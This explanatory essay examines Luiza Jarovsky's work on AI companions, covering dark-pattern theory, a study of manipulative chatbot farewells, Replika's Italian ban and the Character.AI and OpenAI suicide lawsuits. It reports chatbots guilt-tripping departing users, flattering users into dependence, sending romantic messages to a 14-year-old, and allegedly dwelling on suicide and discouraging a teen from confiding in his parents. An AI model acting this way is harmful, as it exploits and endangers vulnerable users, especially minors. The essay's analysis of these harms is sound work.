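# Luiza Jarovsky on AI companions, chatbot harms and the protection of minors

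## Who Luiza Jarovsky is and which chatbots she writes about

Luiza Jarovsky is a lawyer who writes about the law and ethics of artificial intelligence, mostly in Luiza's Newsletter. One of her subjects is AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as a friend, partner or confidant. Courts and legislators in the United States began dealing with such chatbots after families sued Character.AI, which runs an app for talking to invented characters, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over the suicides of teenagers. Jarovsky came to this subject from privacy law, where she had studied how the design of websites and apps steers their users.

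### From data protection to AI

She studied law at the University of São Paulo and then practised for six years, mainly for startups. She went on to take a master's degree at Tel Aviv University, specialising in law and technology, and from 2016 to 2020 she held a fellowship in Privacy & Usability, an EU-funded research training network. Tel Aviv University's *Luiza Jarovsky*, a profile from her time as a doctoral candidate, lists her research topic as "privacy, dark patterns and fairness in data protection". A dark pattern is an interface design that pushes users towards choices that serve the company rather than them. A familiar example is a cookie banner with a bright "accept" button and the option to refuse two menus down.

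Jarovsky published *Improving Consent in Information Privacy through Autonomy-Preserving Protective Measures* in the European Data Protection Law Review in 2018. The International Association of Privacy Professionals gave her its Westin Scholar Award in 2021, according to a Heinrich Böll Foundation biography. She seems to have finished her doctorate between 2024, when a newsletter directory still listed her as a "Ph.D. Researcher", and the spring of 2026, when she was using PhD after her name.

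Jarovsky's newsletter has changed focus as she has. The law professor Daniel Solove once recommended it to readers of his blog, when it was called The Privacy Whisperer. By 2024 it was a weekly on AI policy and regulation with a little over 20,000 subscribers, according to the directory Reletter. A later Reletter entry, *Luiza's Newsletter*, from about April 2026, lists more than 92,000 subscribers and two editions a week.

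Jarovsky also co-founded the AI, Tech & Privacy Academy, which had taught more than 1,400 participants by then. Its main offering is an AI governance course, which she has advertised as eight live lessons over fifteen hours. Paid subscriptions and training courses both sell better when there is a lot of AI regulation, so she has a financial interest in it, though that doesn't make any given argument of hers right or wrong.

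In her description of the newsletter, copied in Newsletterly's *Luiza Jarovsky, PhD*, she says it aims to ensure that "humans remain at the center of AI policies and laws". She then lists nineteen examples of problems that AI raises, including dependency and manipulation. The list is alphabetical, not ranked, and it covers AI in general, including surveillance, scams and unemployment. But any case against AI companions would have to rest on dependency and manipulation, and manipulation by design was close to her field before chatbots could hold a conversation.

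### Her writings on the subject

Only one of the dated pieces below has AI companions in its title. The others are about the related concerns of control over one's own mind and the urgency of regulation.

- **First half of 2023:** "Cognitive Liberty & Privacy in the Age of AI", an episode of her podcast with the law professor Nita Farahany, which appears in Metacast's *Luiza's Podcast*. Cognitive liberty is, roughly, a person's right to control her own mind.
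- **December 2025:** a newsletter edition forecasting more legal action against AI in 2026, with the European Union and American states possibly pushing for stricter rules.
- **March 2026:** an edition arguing that elected authorities must take bold regulatory decisions at once, since inaction could lead to irreversible harm.
- **About the end of March 2026:** "Governing AI Companions", edition 283, a conversation with the researchers Raffaele Ciriello and Jessica Szczuka about their new papers on the risks and governance of AI companions.

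Newsroom America, a news site that logs Jarovsky's output in one-line summaries, wrote the descriptions of the December and early March editions. The list is almost certainly incomplete, because the newsletter had reached edition 336 by mid-October 2026.

Part of the newsletter is behind a paywall, including "Governing AI Companions" and the three editions after it. According to an older description in Sidestack's *Luiza's Newsletter*, paying subscribers get "my critical analyses of AI compliance and regulation topics", while everyone else gets the news. Her fullest reasoning is therefore likely to be in the editions that non-subscribers can't read. Public titles and summaries show what she chose to write about and whom she invited, but not what she concluded, and the lack of a public argument on some point is not evidence that she never made one. An interview is even weaker evidence of her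 views, because she may disagree with her guests. The papers discussed in edition 283, for example, are Ciriello's and Szczuka's.

### What counts as an AI companion

An AI companion is a chatbot built or marketed for an ongoing personal relationship, as friend, partner or confidant. Replika, from the company Luka, is the plain case. Its advertising promises a companion that is "Always there to listen and to talk", as Ellerton (2026), in *Are Chatbots Better Partners?*, quotes it, and Luka claims more than 42 million registered users. (Registered users presumably include everyone who signed up once and never came back.)

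A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is made for many tasks, and some people also use it as a confidant.

Anthropomorphic design means design choices that make software seem to have a human personality, feelings or needs. Giving a chatbot a name and a face is a mild example, and having it tell the user it has been lonely without them is a stronger one. General-purpose chatbots also have some of these features. In Ellerton's article, Szczuka, a psychologist at the University of Duisburg-Essen, attributes this to chatbots following the model of human conversation, which leads them to give off similar social signals. Some people who respond strongly to those signals come to form a relationship through frequent use. If she is right, part of the attraction comes from fluent language itself, which a company could hardly remove without ruining the product. But developers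 can choose whether to train a chatbot not to profess loneliness. Meetali Jain, a lawyer in the cases against the chatbot companies, was referring to this kind of choice when she told Marketplace (2025) that the harms follow from "conscious design decisions".

Scholars define AI companions slightly differently. Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues, who studied what Replika users wrote on Reddit, describe companion apps as ones "that allow creating an anthropomorphised character one can interact with". Browning, in *Stealing Hearts, and Data*, an article on the legal risks of these products, defines them more narrowly as digital personas designed to provide emotional support, show empathy and ask the user personal questions unprompted. The first definition is based on what a user can make with the software and is probably too broad, since anyone can instruct Claude to be a character. The second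 depends on the designer's purpose, which a company can deny.

Users of Character.AI's app invent characters and talk with them. The company told Marketplace that some firms do connect people to AI companions but "we are not one of them", and it calls its business AI entertainment. It told Fortune (2025) that the characters are material for fan fiction and role-play, and that every chat has a disclaimer that a character is not a real person.

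This has some merit. Someone who banters with a pirate captain for one evening has no more of a relationship with him than a reader has with Long John Silver. But the captain is there again the next evening, with the same name and manner, and he answers whatever the user tells him, which no character in a novel can do. The disclaimer doesn't settle much either, because it corrects a false belief that people who grow attached to chatbots often don't have. The Economist's *A new industry of AI companions is emerging* counted Character.AI as a companionship app when it had 20 million monthly users, and that seems the better classification. The definition's wording is "built or marketed", so a product that is evidently good for companionship still qualifies, however the company markets it.

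ChatGPT is harder to classify because it is a general-purpose chatbot that can become a companion through use. A fifteen-year-old might start using it for algebra in September and by April be telling it things she tells nobody else, even though the product has not changed. Fortune's article covers a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT had become a teenager's closest confidant. *AI-powered digital friends, the new threat to teenagers' mental health* (Pascual, 2026) reports psychologists' warnings that young people increasingly turn to such tools for emotional support.

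A chatbot that wasn't sold as a companion can become one without the user setting out to make it one. Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, describes a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts, under the name Vera, who began in 2023 by using AI to work out the calories in her dogs' food. In November 2025, she and a customised version of Claude declared their love for each other. By then it had a name, a strong jaw and a jealous streak. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she told Tait. Vera is not a minor, and a single case can't show how often this happens.

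The definition by product and the definition by use cover different chatbots, so it matters which one a critic or legislator adopts. A rule for products marketed as companions would miss the case of the girl with the algebra homework, but one for anything a person might confide in would cover every chatbot on the market.

Jarovsky does not say in her public summaries which definition she prefers. The title of edition 283 includes the term "AI Companions", but the summary does not make clear whether ChatGPT can be one. Her list of AI's problems includes dependency and manipulation but does not tie either to a type of product. This would fit a definition by use, but it would also fit several other positions, so the list is too little evidence to infer her view.

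### How many young people use them

The best recent figure on AI companion use comes from an online survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which the polling company Gallup published with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital in November 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% said they had used AI as a companion. 68% had asked it for advice, which must include both practical and emotional questions, so some of them were probably confiding in it.

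In most countries, young people were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium quality than as high or low. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of those in Poland. Around 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether lonely people seek out the chatbots, whether the chatbots affect their social lives, or whether something else explains both.

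UNC Media Hub's *The hidden dangers of AI therapy for teens* cites a much higher figure from an older American survey. In July 2025, Common Sense Media, a group that studies children's use of media, found that 72% of American teenagers had used AI chatbots as companions, and nearly one in eight had sought emotional or mental-health support from them. The surveys covered different ages and countries, and respondents interpret "companion" more or less broadly depending on how the question introduces it, so the difference between 72% and 33% should not be read as a decline. The 33% figure is the more cautious one to use, and it is still a large share of young people.

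Besides the surveys, there is data on what people actually send to general-purpose chatbots. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of messages, compared with 28.8% for practical guidance, 24.4% for seeking information and 23.9% for writing. This is hard to reconcile with Browning's statement that therapy and companionship had become the number-one use of generative AI chatbots in 2025. His claim also covers dedicated companion apps, but for ChatGPT, at least, the message count is much better evidence.

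That figure is a share of messages, though, not people. A student who sends fifty questions about schoolwork for every one about her unhappiness would also have a share of about 2%, and the dispute over ChatGPT is about users like her.

Zhao and colleagues also give a reason not to assume that the homework phase is harmless. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of participants, but the long break still reduced loneliness relative to the short one (a coefficient of −0.10, p = 0.03). The difference remained two weeks after people had gone back to using AI (−0.16, p = 0.02). People on the long break also met more people in person, and some said they had asked others for help with things they would normally have used the chatbot for.

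The effects are small and the first is barely statistically significant, so much depends on whether others can replicate the result. If it holds, the fifteen-year-old loses contact with the classmate she would otherwise have asked about the algebra, even before she confides anything.

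## Emotional manipulation and dependence

Jarovsky developed an account of manipulation in her work on privacy, before ChatGPT existed. In *Dark Patterns in Personal Data Collection* (2022), she examined signup screens, cookie banners and privacy settings, and asked how European data-protection law could curb the tricks in them. The paper contains most of the steps of an argument against the way companies design AI companions.

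### From cookie banners to AI companions

Jarovsky defines a dark pattern as "user interface design choices that manipulate the data subject's decision-making process" in ways that harm the privacy of the data subject (the person the data is about) and benefit the service provider. Following Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, she defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weak points in how they decide. She identifies these weak points as cognitive biases, such as people's habit of sticking with whichever option is already ticked.

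Carried over to AI companions, the argument would go like this:

1. Interfaces look neutral, but professionals with expertise in steering people choose how they work. (In the paper.)
2. Some of those choices exploit predictable weaknesses in people's judgement. (In the paper.)
3. Users can do little about this short of leaving the service, so designers are responsible for the effects, whatever they intended. (In the paper.)
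4. Dark patterns can affect people's emotions and attention as well as their data. (In the paper, but only in passing.)
5. What a companion says to its user is a design choice, and guilt, loneliness and attachment are among the weaknesses it can exploit. (Added.)
6. Companies use this to keep people talking, which leaves them worse off. (Added.)

Treating a chatbot's words as a design choice goes beyond Jarovsky's paper, which mentions manipulative AI in a footnote among the techniques it leaves aside. The extension seems fair because a companion company chooses what to train the model for and which of its behaviors to correct before release, even though nobody there writes each sentence the way a designer writes the label on a button. Michal Luria, who co-wrote a taxonomy of dark patterns in chatbots, already makes this extension. She said on a Tech Policy Press podcast that dark patterns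 can be "any type of interaction" that nudges the user in the company's interest. Her definition is looser than Jarovsky's because it doesn't require harm to the user, and it would probably cover a polite suggestion to upgrade.

The requirement of intention is harder to apply to chatbots. A model might learn to plead from the human conversations in its training data, or because training rewarded longer chats, even if nobody at the company wanted it to. Jarovsky says that a dark pattern must be both manipulative and malicious, and she counts any design that makes the individual worse off as malicious, even if the designer meant no harm. But the definition of manipulation she borrows still contains the word "intentionally". To cover chatbots, she would have to drop intention from that definition too, or argue that a company intends the pleading if it knows about it and does nothing to stop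 it.

The hardest thing to establish is that the user ends up worse off. Jarovsky concedes in her paper that calling something a dark pattern involves a moral judgement, and one grey area she mentions is a design that makes people spend more time online with other people. More time with a chatbot is presumably a grey area too. A critic could try to prove psychological harm, but that would require long-term evidence.

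But the paper also treats any manipulative technique that leads people to share more personal data as a harm to privacy. People tell AI companions about their moods and their marriages, and the longer they talk, the more they share. If a company uses manipulation to keep someone talking, the practice therefore fits her 2022 definition, given the extension to chatbots' words, even if no one can show that the user became lonelier.

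### Manipulation, persuasion and warmth

Emotional manipulation means using a person's feelings to steer what they do in ways that bypass their considered choice. Suppose a woman tells her AI companion at midnight that she is going to bed. If it wishes her good night and adds that it was a lovely conversation, that is ordinary warmth, which may deepen her attachment over the months but doesn't press her to do anything. If it reminds her that she wanted to finish a job application tonight and offers to help with the last paragraph, that is persuasion, because the reason is her own and she can weigh it against being tired.

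Or the chatbot could answer with the line in the title of the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). This makes leaving feel unkind without giving her a reason to stay up.

Nobody would call it a dark pattern if a user's friend said "don't go yet", because he would be telling her something true, that he would like her to stay, and she may want to take that into account. A chatbot that says something similar won't miss her, as far as anyone knows, and the company behind it gains from a longer session.

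The chatbot's line isn't covert, since the woman can read it. Open guilt-tripping might therefore not be manipulation under the definition from Susser and his co-authors. Jarovsky also cites a definition from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, under which a design is manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. Sunstein's definition fits better, because guilt can keep the woman up without her reflecting at all, even if she notices where it comes from.

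Another of Jarovsky's definitions fits the example less well. *AI-driven dark patterns in UX design*, a Bootcamp article for designers written when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, quotes her as proposing that AI dark patterns try to make people believe that AI-generated media is authentic, or that they are dealing with a human. The woman in the example knows that her companion is software. If deception about that were the whole problem, a clear label would solve it, and Replika would deserve little blame. The 2022 account is a better basis for a case against companion apps.

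### What happens when users say goodbye

In 2025, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied the moment when users say goodbye to an AI companion. Users often do so before they end a conversation, according to Harvard VPAL's summary of the research, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026). This gives the app a chance to respond before they leave.

The researchers collected 1,200 real farewells from the most-downloaded companion apps and classified the replies. About 37% of the replies contained at least one of six manipulative tactics. These included complaining that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something the user would miss, claiming to suffer from neglect, pressing for an answer, and writing as if the chatbot could hold the user back. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that the number was "much, much larger than any of us had anticipated".

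The audit measured how common such replies are. To test whether they work, the team ran four preregistered experiments with a nationally representative sample of 3,300 American adults, who talked to chatbots that the researchers controlled. The manipulative replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

That is the largest effect, not the typical one, and the baseline is presumably low because most people leave after saying goodbye. For example, if people who got a plain farewell sent one more message in every two chats, fourteen times as many would be seven messages per chat. That is trivial on one evening, but it might not be every evening for a year.

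For an argument like Jarovsky's, the reasons people stayed matter more than the multiplier. Curiosity and anger from reactance, the resentment people feel when someone tries to restrict their freedom, explained why they stayed, while enjoyment did not. They apparently wanted to find out what the chatbot had been hinting at, or to object to its tone. A company therefore can't use the longer sessions as proof that its users like the product, which would otherwise be the obvious defence.

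Harvard VPAL reports that curiosity was less effective at keeping people talking when they suspected an intent to manipulate them. This tactic therefore seems to depend on going unnoticed, and it is manipulation even under the definition that requires covertness. Guilt and coercion are different because people who get angry at them have usually noticed the pressure.

In a final experiment, the same tactics made participants more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, and more likely to think the company legally liable. Needy and coercive language had the worst effects. This gives companies a commercial reason to stop using these tactics. But companion apps already lose many users in the long run, and a team that measures success in minutes per session will see longer sessions at once, while the loss of users will show up months later and the team may never connect it to the tactics.

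The experiments had no participants under 18. Guilt might keep a child in a chat more easily than an adult, or the child might simply close the app. Companions do reach children. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that the iOS version of the Grok app reportedly had an age rating of 12 when its companion chatbot came out, and that the company Curio sells talking stuffed animals for children as young as three. The researchers also measured what people did just after a goodbye, not over months of use, so their results don't show that manipulative farewells make anyone dependent, lonelier or ill.

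The AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group, counted 276 dark patterns and 171 instances of anthropomorphic design in five of the most popular companion apps. Its researchers went through each app from sign-up to paid subscription and annotated what they saw by hand. Such counts depend on how finely the annotators divide up a screen, so they don't measure harm, but they do suggest that pleading with users who say goodbye isn't an isolated lapse.

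### Replika and the Italian order

Someone is dependent on a companion if she finds it hard to do without. The direct test would be to take away or alter people's companions, but ethics boards would be reluctant to approve that. Luka, the company behind Replika, did something close to this in February 2023.

Replika's paid tier cost $70 a year. Subscribers could choose whether the chatbot was their friend, mentor or romantic partner, and could have sexually explicit chats with it. On 3 February the Italian data-protection authority found that Replika violated EU data-protection law. It considered the app a risk to children and emotionally vulnerable people because Luka, the company behind Replika, neither verified users' ages nor had other protections. The authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data by 23 February. Luka then switched off the explicit chat.

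Replika users on Reddit have described feeling betrayed when an update changed how their companion behaved. In an earlier study, De Freitas found that about half of Replika's users had romantic relationships with their companions, according to Harvard Gazette. Luka later restored explicit chat for people who had joined before the update. A year after the order, it was still selling an upgrade to "Romantic Partner", according to Mozilla's *Replika* (2024), a review that carries a privacy warning about the app.

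Distress alone doesn't prove dependence. People who have paid for a year of a service have reason to be angry when it disappears, and people grieve for lost friends without being dependent on them in any worrying sense. But Replika's users had become attached to something that Luka owned and could change overnight without asking them, which no company can do to a friend.

The regulator was not obviously to blame for this. Its order concerned the data of people in Italy and the lack of protection for children, and Luka seems to have decided on its own to remove a feature that consenting adults were paying for. Still, a regulator that acts against a product people love should expect the company to respond in ways that hurt its users.

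Robert Sparrow of Monash University makes a stronger claim about dependence, telling the Pulitzer Center that Replika's business model isolates people, so they feel lonelier and want more contact with the app. Replika's creator, Eugenia Kuyda, says she wants to counter this by moving towards a donation-based model. The cycle Sparrow describes is plausible, but neither the farewell study nor the Replika episode establishes it. Gallup's survey couldn't show whether the chatbots cause loneliness or attract lonely people.

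The year before the Italian order, Jarovsky had argued that regulators and courts lacked obvious legal tools against dark patterns. She thought lawmakers could adapt and amend the existing EU framework to supply them, mainly by tightening the rules on consent and reformulating the principle that data processing must be fair. The order partly supports her argument, because a privacy regulator acted against an AI companion before the EU had passed its AI Act, which bans some manipulative systems. But the authority's complaints were about transparency and missing safeguards, not manipulation, so the order didn't test her proposal on fairness.

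The authority fined Luka €5 million in April 2025, according to The Cynical Nerd, a personal blog. The blogger had also connected Replika to a Google account as a test and then couldn't find a way to disconnect it in the app. When the blogger deleted the Replika account, the app displayed the message "Is this the end?" That is one person's experience, and the message is mild compared with those in the farewell study. But it shows how closely the two concerns are linked. The more a user has told her companion, the better it can respond to her and the more she gives up by leaving, while the company holds the record of what she said.

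### The objection from adult choice

Most adults who use AI companions know they are talking to software, and some feel less lonely as a result of using them. Even *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* lists better emotional well-being, more autonomy and improved relationships with other people as possible benefits. If a widower talks to Replika in the evenings, knows it is software and sleeps better afterwards, he seems to have made a sensible choice, and it is hard to see why a lawyer or regulator should overrule him.

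Jarovsky answered a version of this objection in 2022, when she discussed nudges, which are designs that steer people without forbidding any option, such as putting fruit at eye level. She calls the argument that people can still choose something else "weak", because a nudge that works leaves them little or no room for reflection. She also argues that the law should assume what she calls *Homo manipulable* rather than *Homo economicus*, the rational chooser of economic theory, because *Homo manipulable* reflects how people really behave.

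This is a good reply in the case of the midnight guilt trip. The woman is free to go to bed, but the experiments suggest that people in her position stay without enjoying it. The reply is much weaker for the widower, because he has had months to think about his evenings with Replika and nothing suggests that he decided without reflection.

Jarovsky's own reasons count in the widower's favour. She objects to nudges partly because autonomy matters, and because people may do better when they make a well-considered choice that fits their own values. She also warns that well-meant designs can do harm when their designers assume what is good for people without consulting them. Anyone who took away the widower's companion for his own good would be making the same assumption about him.

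Her 2022 reasoning therefore supports limiting what a companion may do to an adult user, but not banning companions for adults. She may have changed her view since then, and may well have discussed the question in her conversation with Ciriello and Szczuka.

The appeal to adult choice also assumes that people know what they are choosing, and with AI companions they often can't. Vera, the woman who fell in love with Claude, started by asking an AI about her dogs' food. Someone who paid for a romantic partner on Replika in January 2023 could not have known that Luka would change it in February.

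## The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

The argument from adult choice doesn't cover minors, and the best-known lawsuits against chatbot companies are about them. Jarovsky's known public statements on litigation are short and general. In December 2025, she forecast more legal action against AI. In October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Texas Lawsuit Against OpenAI Could Serve as Template for AI Litigation* (2026), she wrote in edition 338 that a new suit by Texas against OpenAI could become a template for other states and countries that want to push AI companies to prioritise safety.

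Jarovsky doesn't name the families' cases in either statement, or say whom she holds responsible for a teenager's death and on what legal ground. But she evidently thinks lawsuits can change how companies behave, and the cases against Character.AI and OpenAI are a good test of that.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, says he began to change in 2023. He quit the junior varsity basketball team, his grades dropped and he shut himself in his room, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. The family found him a tutor and a therapist. Garcia says she learned only after his death about his relationship with a Character.AI chatbot named after Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*.

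In October 2024 she sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the Julian De Freitas who studied farewells), and Google in federal court. She says Google helped develop and finance the product. Tech Justice Law, which represents Sewell's parents along with the Social Media Victims Law Center, alleges that the characters sent him romantic messages and at least once urged him to stay "loyal" by avoiding other women. It also alleges that when he expressed suicidal thoughts, no meaningful safeguard activated and the chatbot kept returning to the subject.

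Part of the case rested on product liability, a maker's legal responsibility for harm caused by a defective product or missing warnings. A product can have a defective design even if it works as the maker intended. A lawnmower without a blade guard is an example, and someone injured by it would usually argue that the maker could have made it safer by adding a guard.

Garcia's lawsuit treated the characters' likeness to people as a design defect. *A Vaccine for Anthropomorphism of AI*, a forum post, quotes a passage of the complaint in which her lawyers argue that the company didn't have to make its characters as human-like as possible, and that doing so was "simply a more lucrative design choice". A safer design might have been a character that dropped its persona as soon as a user mentioned suicide, or an app that didn't admit 14-year-olds.

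Product liability would also avoid the intent requirement in the definition of manipulation that Jarovsky borrows, because a family has to prove only that the design was unreasonably dangerous, not that anyone at the company meant to exploit a lonely boy. Gordon-Tapiero's *A Liability Framework for AI Companions* proposes applying product liability to companions in general, partly because it could reduce the risks while preserving the benefits. The widower could keep talking to Replika in the evenings, and Luka would be liable if a defect in the app injured him.

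### The speech defence and the settlement

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that she rejected the First Amendment argument. Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, made a broader claim in a statement published in the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*. She said the judge had recognised a grieving mother's right to hold companies accountable for "marketing a defective product".

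The order itself was narrower. Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, so the company could have raised the point again. She also accepted that the app was a product only where the claims concerned defects in the app, not ideas or expressions within it.

The line between a product's features and its expression is hard to draw for a chatbot. A missing age check is clearly a feature of the app, but a declaration of love is expression from a model that the company could have trained differently. If a court treated a companion's words as a design choice, the romantic messages would count as part of the defect. Otherwise, Garcia would have had to rely on the missing age check and safeguards. She might still have won, but the precedent would have been much less useful to critics of emotional manipulation.

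Chatbot companies might also claim the immunity that American law gives websites for what other people post on them. A former Google lawyer, now a technology-law scholar, explains in Worldcrunch that Google can host old discussion groups about suicide because the dangerous advice in them is someone else's speech. A chatbot trained on the same discussions writes its own answer, so it is harder to argue that the immunity covers it. Character.AI has a slightly better claim to immunity than OpenAI because users invent the characters, but the user who describes a character doesn't write its replies.

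Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before any of this reached a jury. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* reports five settled cases, in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, all on confidential terms.

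The settlement is little evidence of fault, because companies settle weak claims as well as strong ones. It left open whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death and whether Google was responsible for a product it had allegedly financed. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but a trial court's ruling doesn't bind them.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, used ChatGPT from September 2024 until the day he died by suicide in April 2025, according to Verfassungsblog (2025). His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025), they allege that ChatGPT's GPT-4o model made Adam psychologically dependent through sycophancy (flattery and agreement) and then encouraged his suicide. They also allege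 that it cut him off from people he loved and, according to Fortune, that it brought up suicide many times more often than he did.

OpenAI denied in its November 2025 answer that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. The company argued that he had misused the product by getting around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025) had also reported that the chatbot suggested a help line "again and again" but that he was able to bypass its protections.

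Both sides can use those referrals. OpenAI can argue that its safeguard worked until the user defeated it. But makers are generally expected to plan for foreseeable misuse, and a distressed teenager talking his way past a safeguard is quite predictable. If a chatbot has recommended a help line a hundred times, there have also been repeated signs that something is wrong, so the Raines can ask why OpenAI let the conversation go on.

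This is still a harder case than Garcia's, because OpenAI sells ChatGPT for general use. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* gives that as a reason the case matters, since it could expose problems across all chatbots, but the group sides with the plaintiffs. A jury would see little loss in keeping a romantic character from a 14-year-old, but ChatGPT's patience and agreeable manner also make it a good algebra tutor. The Raines therefore have a stronger argument against what ChatGPT did after Adam mentioned suicide than against its general manner.

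The encyclopedia entry *Raine v. OpenAI* listed the case as ongoing in the spring of 2026, and there seems to have been no verdict since. Other families have also sued. The law-journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes a suit by the parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, so the litigation also involves adults. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three further suits against OpenAI in the same San Francisco court, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

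### Linking a design choice to a death

If Garcia's case had gone to trial, she would, roughly, have had to persuade a jury that a defect in the chatbot's design contributed substantially to Sewell's death, and that the company could have foreseen such a result. Showing that he talked to the chatbot shortly before he died would not have been enough. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link between someone else's fault and the death, although there are exceptions.

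The defence could have started by asking whether the boy's problems began before he used the app. Withdrawal and falling grades might be effects of the app, but they are also common signs of depression, and a depressed boy might turn to a chatbot because he had already withdrawn from his friends.

Base rates also make it hard to tell whether chatbots contributed to these deaths. More than half of surveyed American adults say they have used chatbots like ChatGPT. If people who die by suicide use them about as often as everyone else, around half of the adults who die this way will have used one, even if chatbots have no effect on suicide. Some of them will have left disturbing conversations behind. OpenAI has estimated that in any given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations that show explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Michigan Public's *She told no one about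 her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) calculates that this would be more than 1.35 million people if ChatGPT has 900 million users.

The Techdirt article *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* argues that people look for something to blame after a suicide, and that the target has moved from cyberbullying to social media to Amazon and now to generative AI. Some users may also be alive because of a chatbot, which is why Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) finds the number of suicidal people turning to ChatGPT both horrifying and hopeful.

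These are good objections to the claim that chatbots raise the suicide rate, which nobody has shown. They are weaker against an individual lawsuit, because a jury doesn't have to decide whether ChatGPT prevents more deaths than it causes. Similarly, a car maker can't excuse a faulty brake by pointing to the people its cars have taken to hospital.

The families also have a word-for-word record of the conversations, which is rare in disputes over a suicide. The Raines allege that ChatGPT dissuaded Adam from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts. If the record confirms this, it would be far stronger evidence than the number of hours he spent on the app, because telling a parent was one of the most likely ways for him to get help. It still wouldn't prove that he would otherwise have told them, or that he would have lived.

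The farewell experiments are less useful in these lawsuits, because nobody has tested the several further steps between a longer chat and a teenager's death. A specific failure during a crisis is easier to prove than dependence that built up over months, so individual lawsuits may do least about dependence, the harm closest to Jarovsky's earlier work.

The states' lawsuits avoid some of this difficulty. Under consumer-protection law, a state can usually win by showing that a company's practices were unfair or deceptive, without proving that they caused a particular child's death. On 14 October 2026 eight states, including Arizona, Kansas and West Virginia, announced suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states had filed separately but used the same lawyers, and that their complaints shared large identical passages.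 Many of the accusations resembled those Meta settled in August.

Texas was not one of the eight, but those eight do support Jarovsky's idea that one government's suit can serve as a template for others. The litigation over social media seems to have provided an earlier template. A complaint is much easier to copy from Kansas to Nebraska than to another country, where the courts apply different law.

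### Character.AI's ban, bankruptcy and sale

On 29 October 2025, while Garcia's case was still pending, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. According to Toppo, the ban was to take effect by 25 November, and under-18s would be limited to two hours a day until then. TIME described it as a huge pivot in the wake of the lawsuits. No verdict had forced the change, so it is probably the best evidence for Jarovsky's view that litigation can push companies towards safety, although investigations and bad publicity may also have contributed.

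The effect on teenagers is less clear. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found Reddit threads full of teenagers pleading for alternatives, and smaller developers trying to recruit them. One expert told the Bureau that small platforms were "slipping through the cracks" of Britain's online safety law. A teenager who moved to one of these platforms may now be talking to a similar character with fewer safeguards, and there may be little to gain from suing the company that runs it.

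Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It then put its assets up for sale, including users' accounts and chat logs. It is unclear how far the lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy.

One bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was one day old when Character.AI chose its offer as the opening bid for the app and user data. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the company tried to keep the backer secret until the judge made disclosure a condition of going ahead. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Forty-two attorneys general moved to block the sale. They say the data includes the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to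 minors.

Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's bankruptcy auction in early December with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the cash part is $24.7 million and that a court hearing is still to come. Disney is to pay $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property.

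Buyers in this kind of bankruptcy sale can usually take a business without most of the old claims against it. If that happens here, people with unpaid claims against Character.AI will have to seek payment mainly from the sale proceeds, while the app keeps operating under a new owner. That makes liability a weaker deterrent for a startup than for a company with OpenAI's resources.

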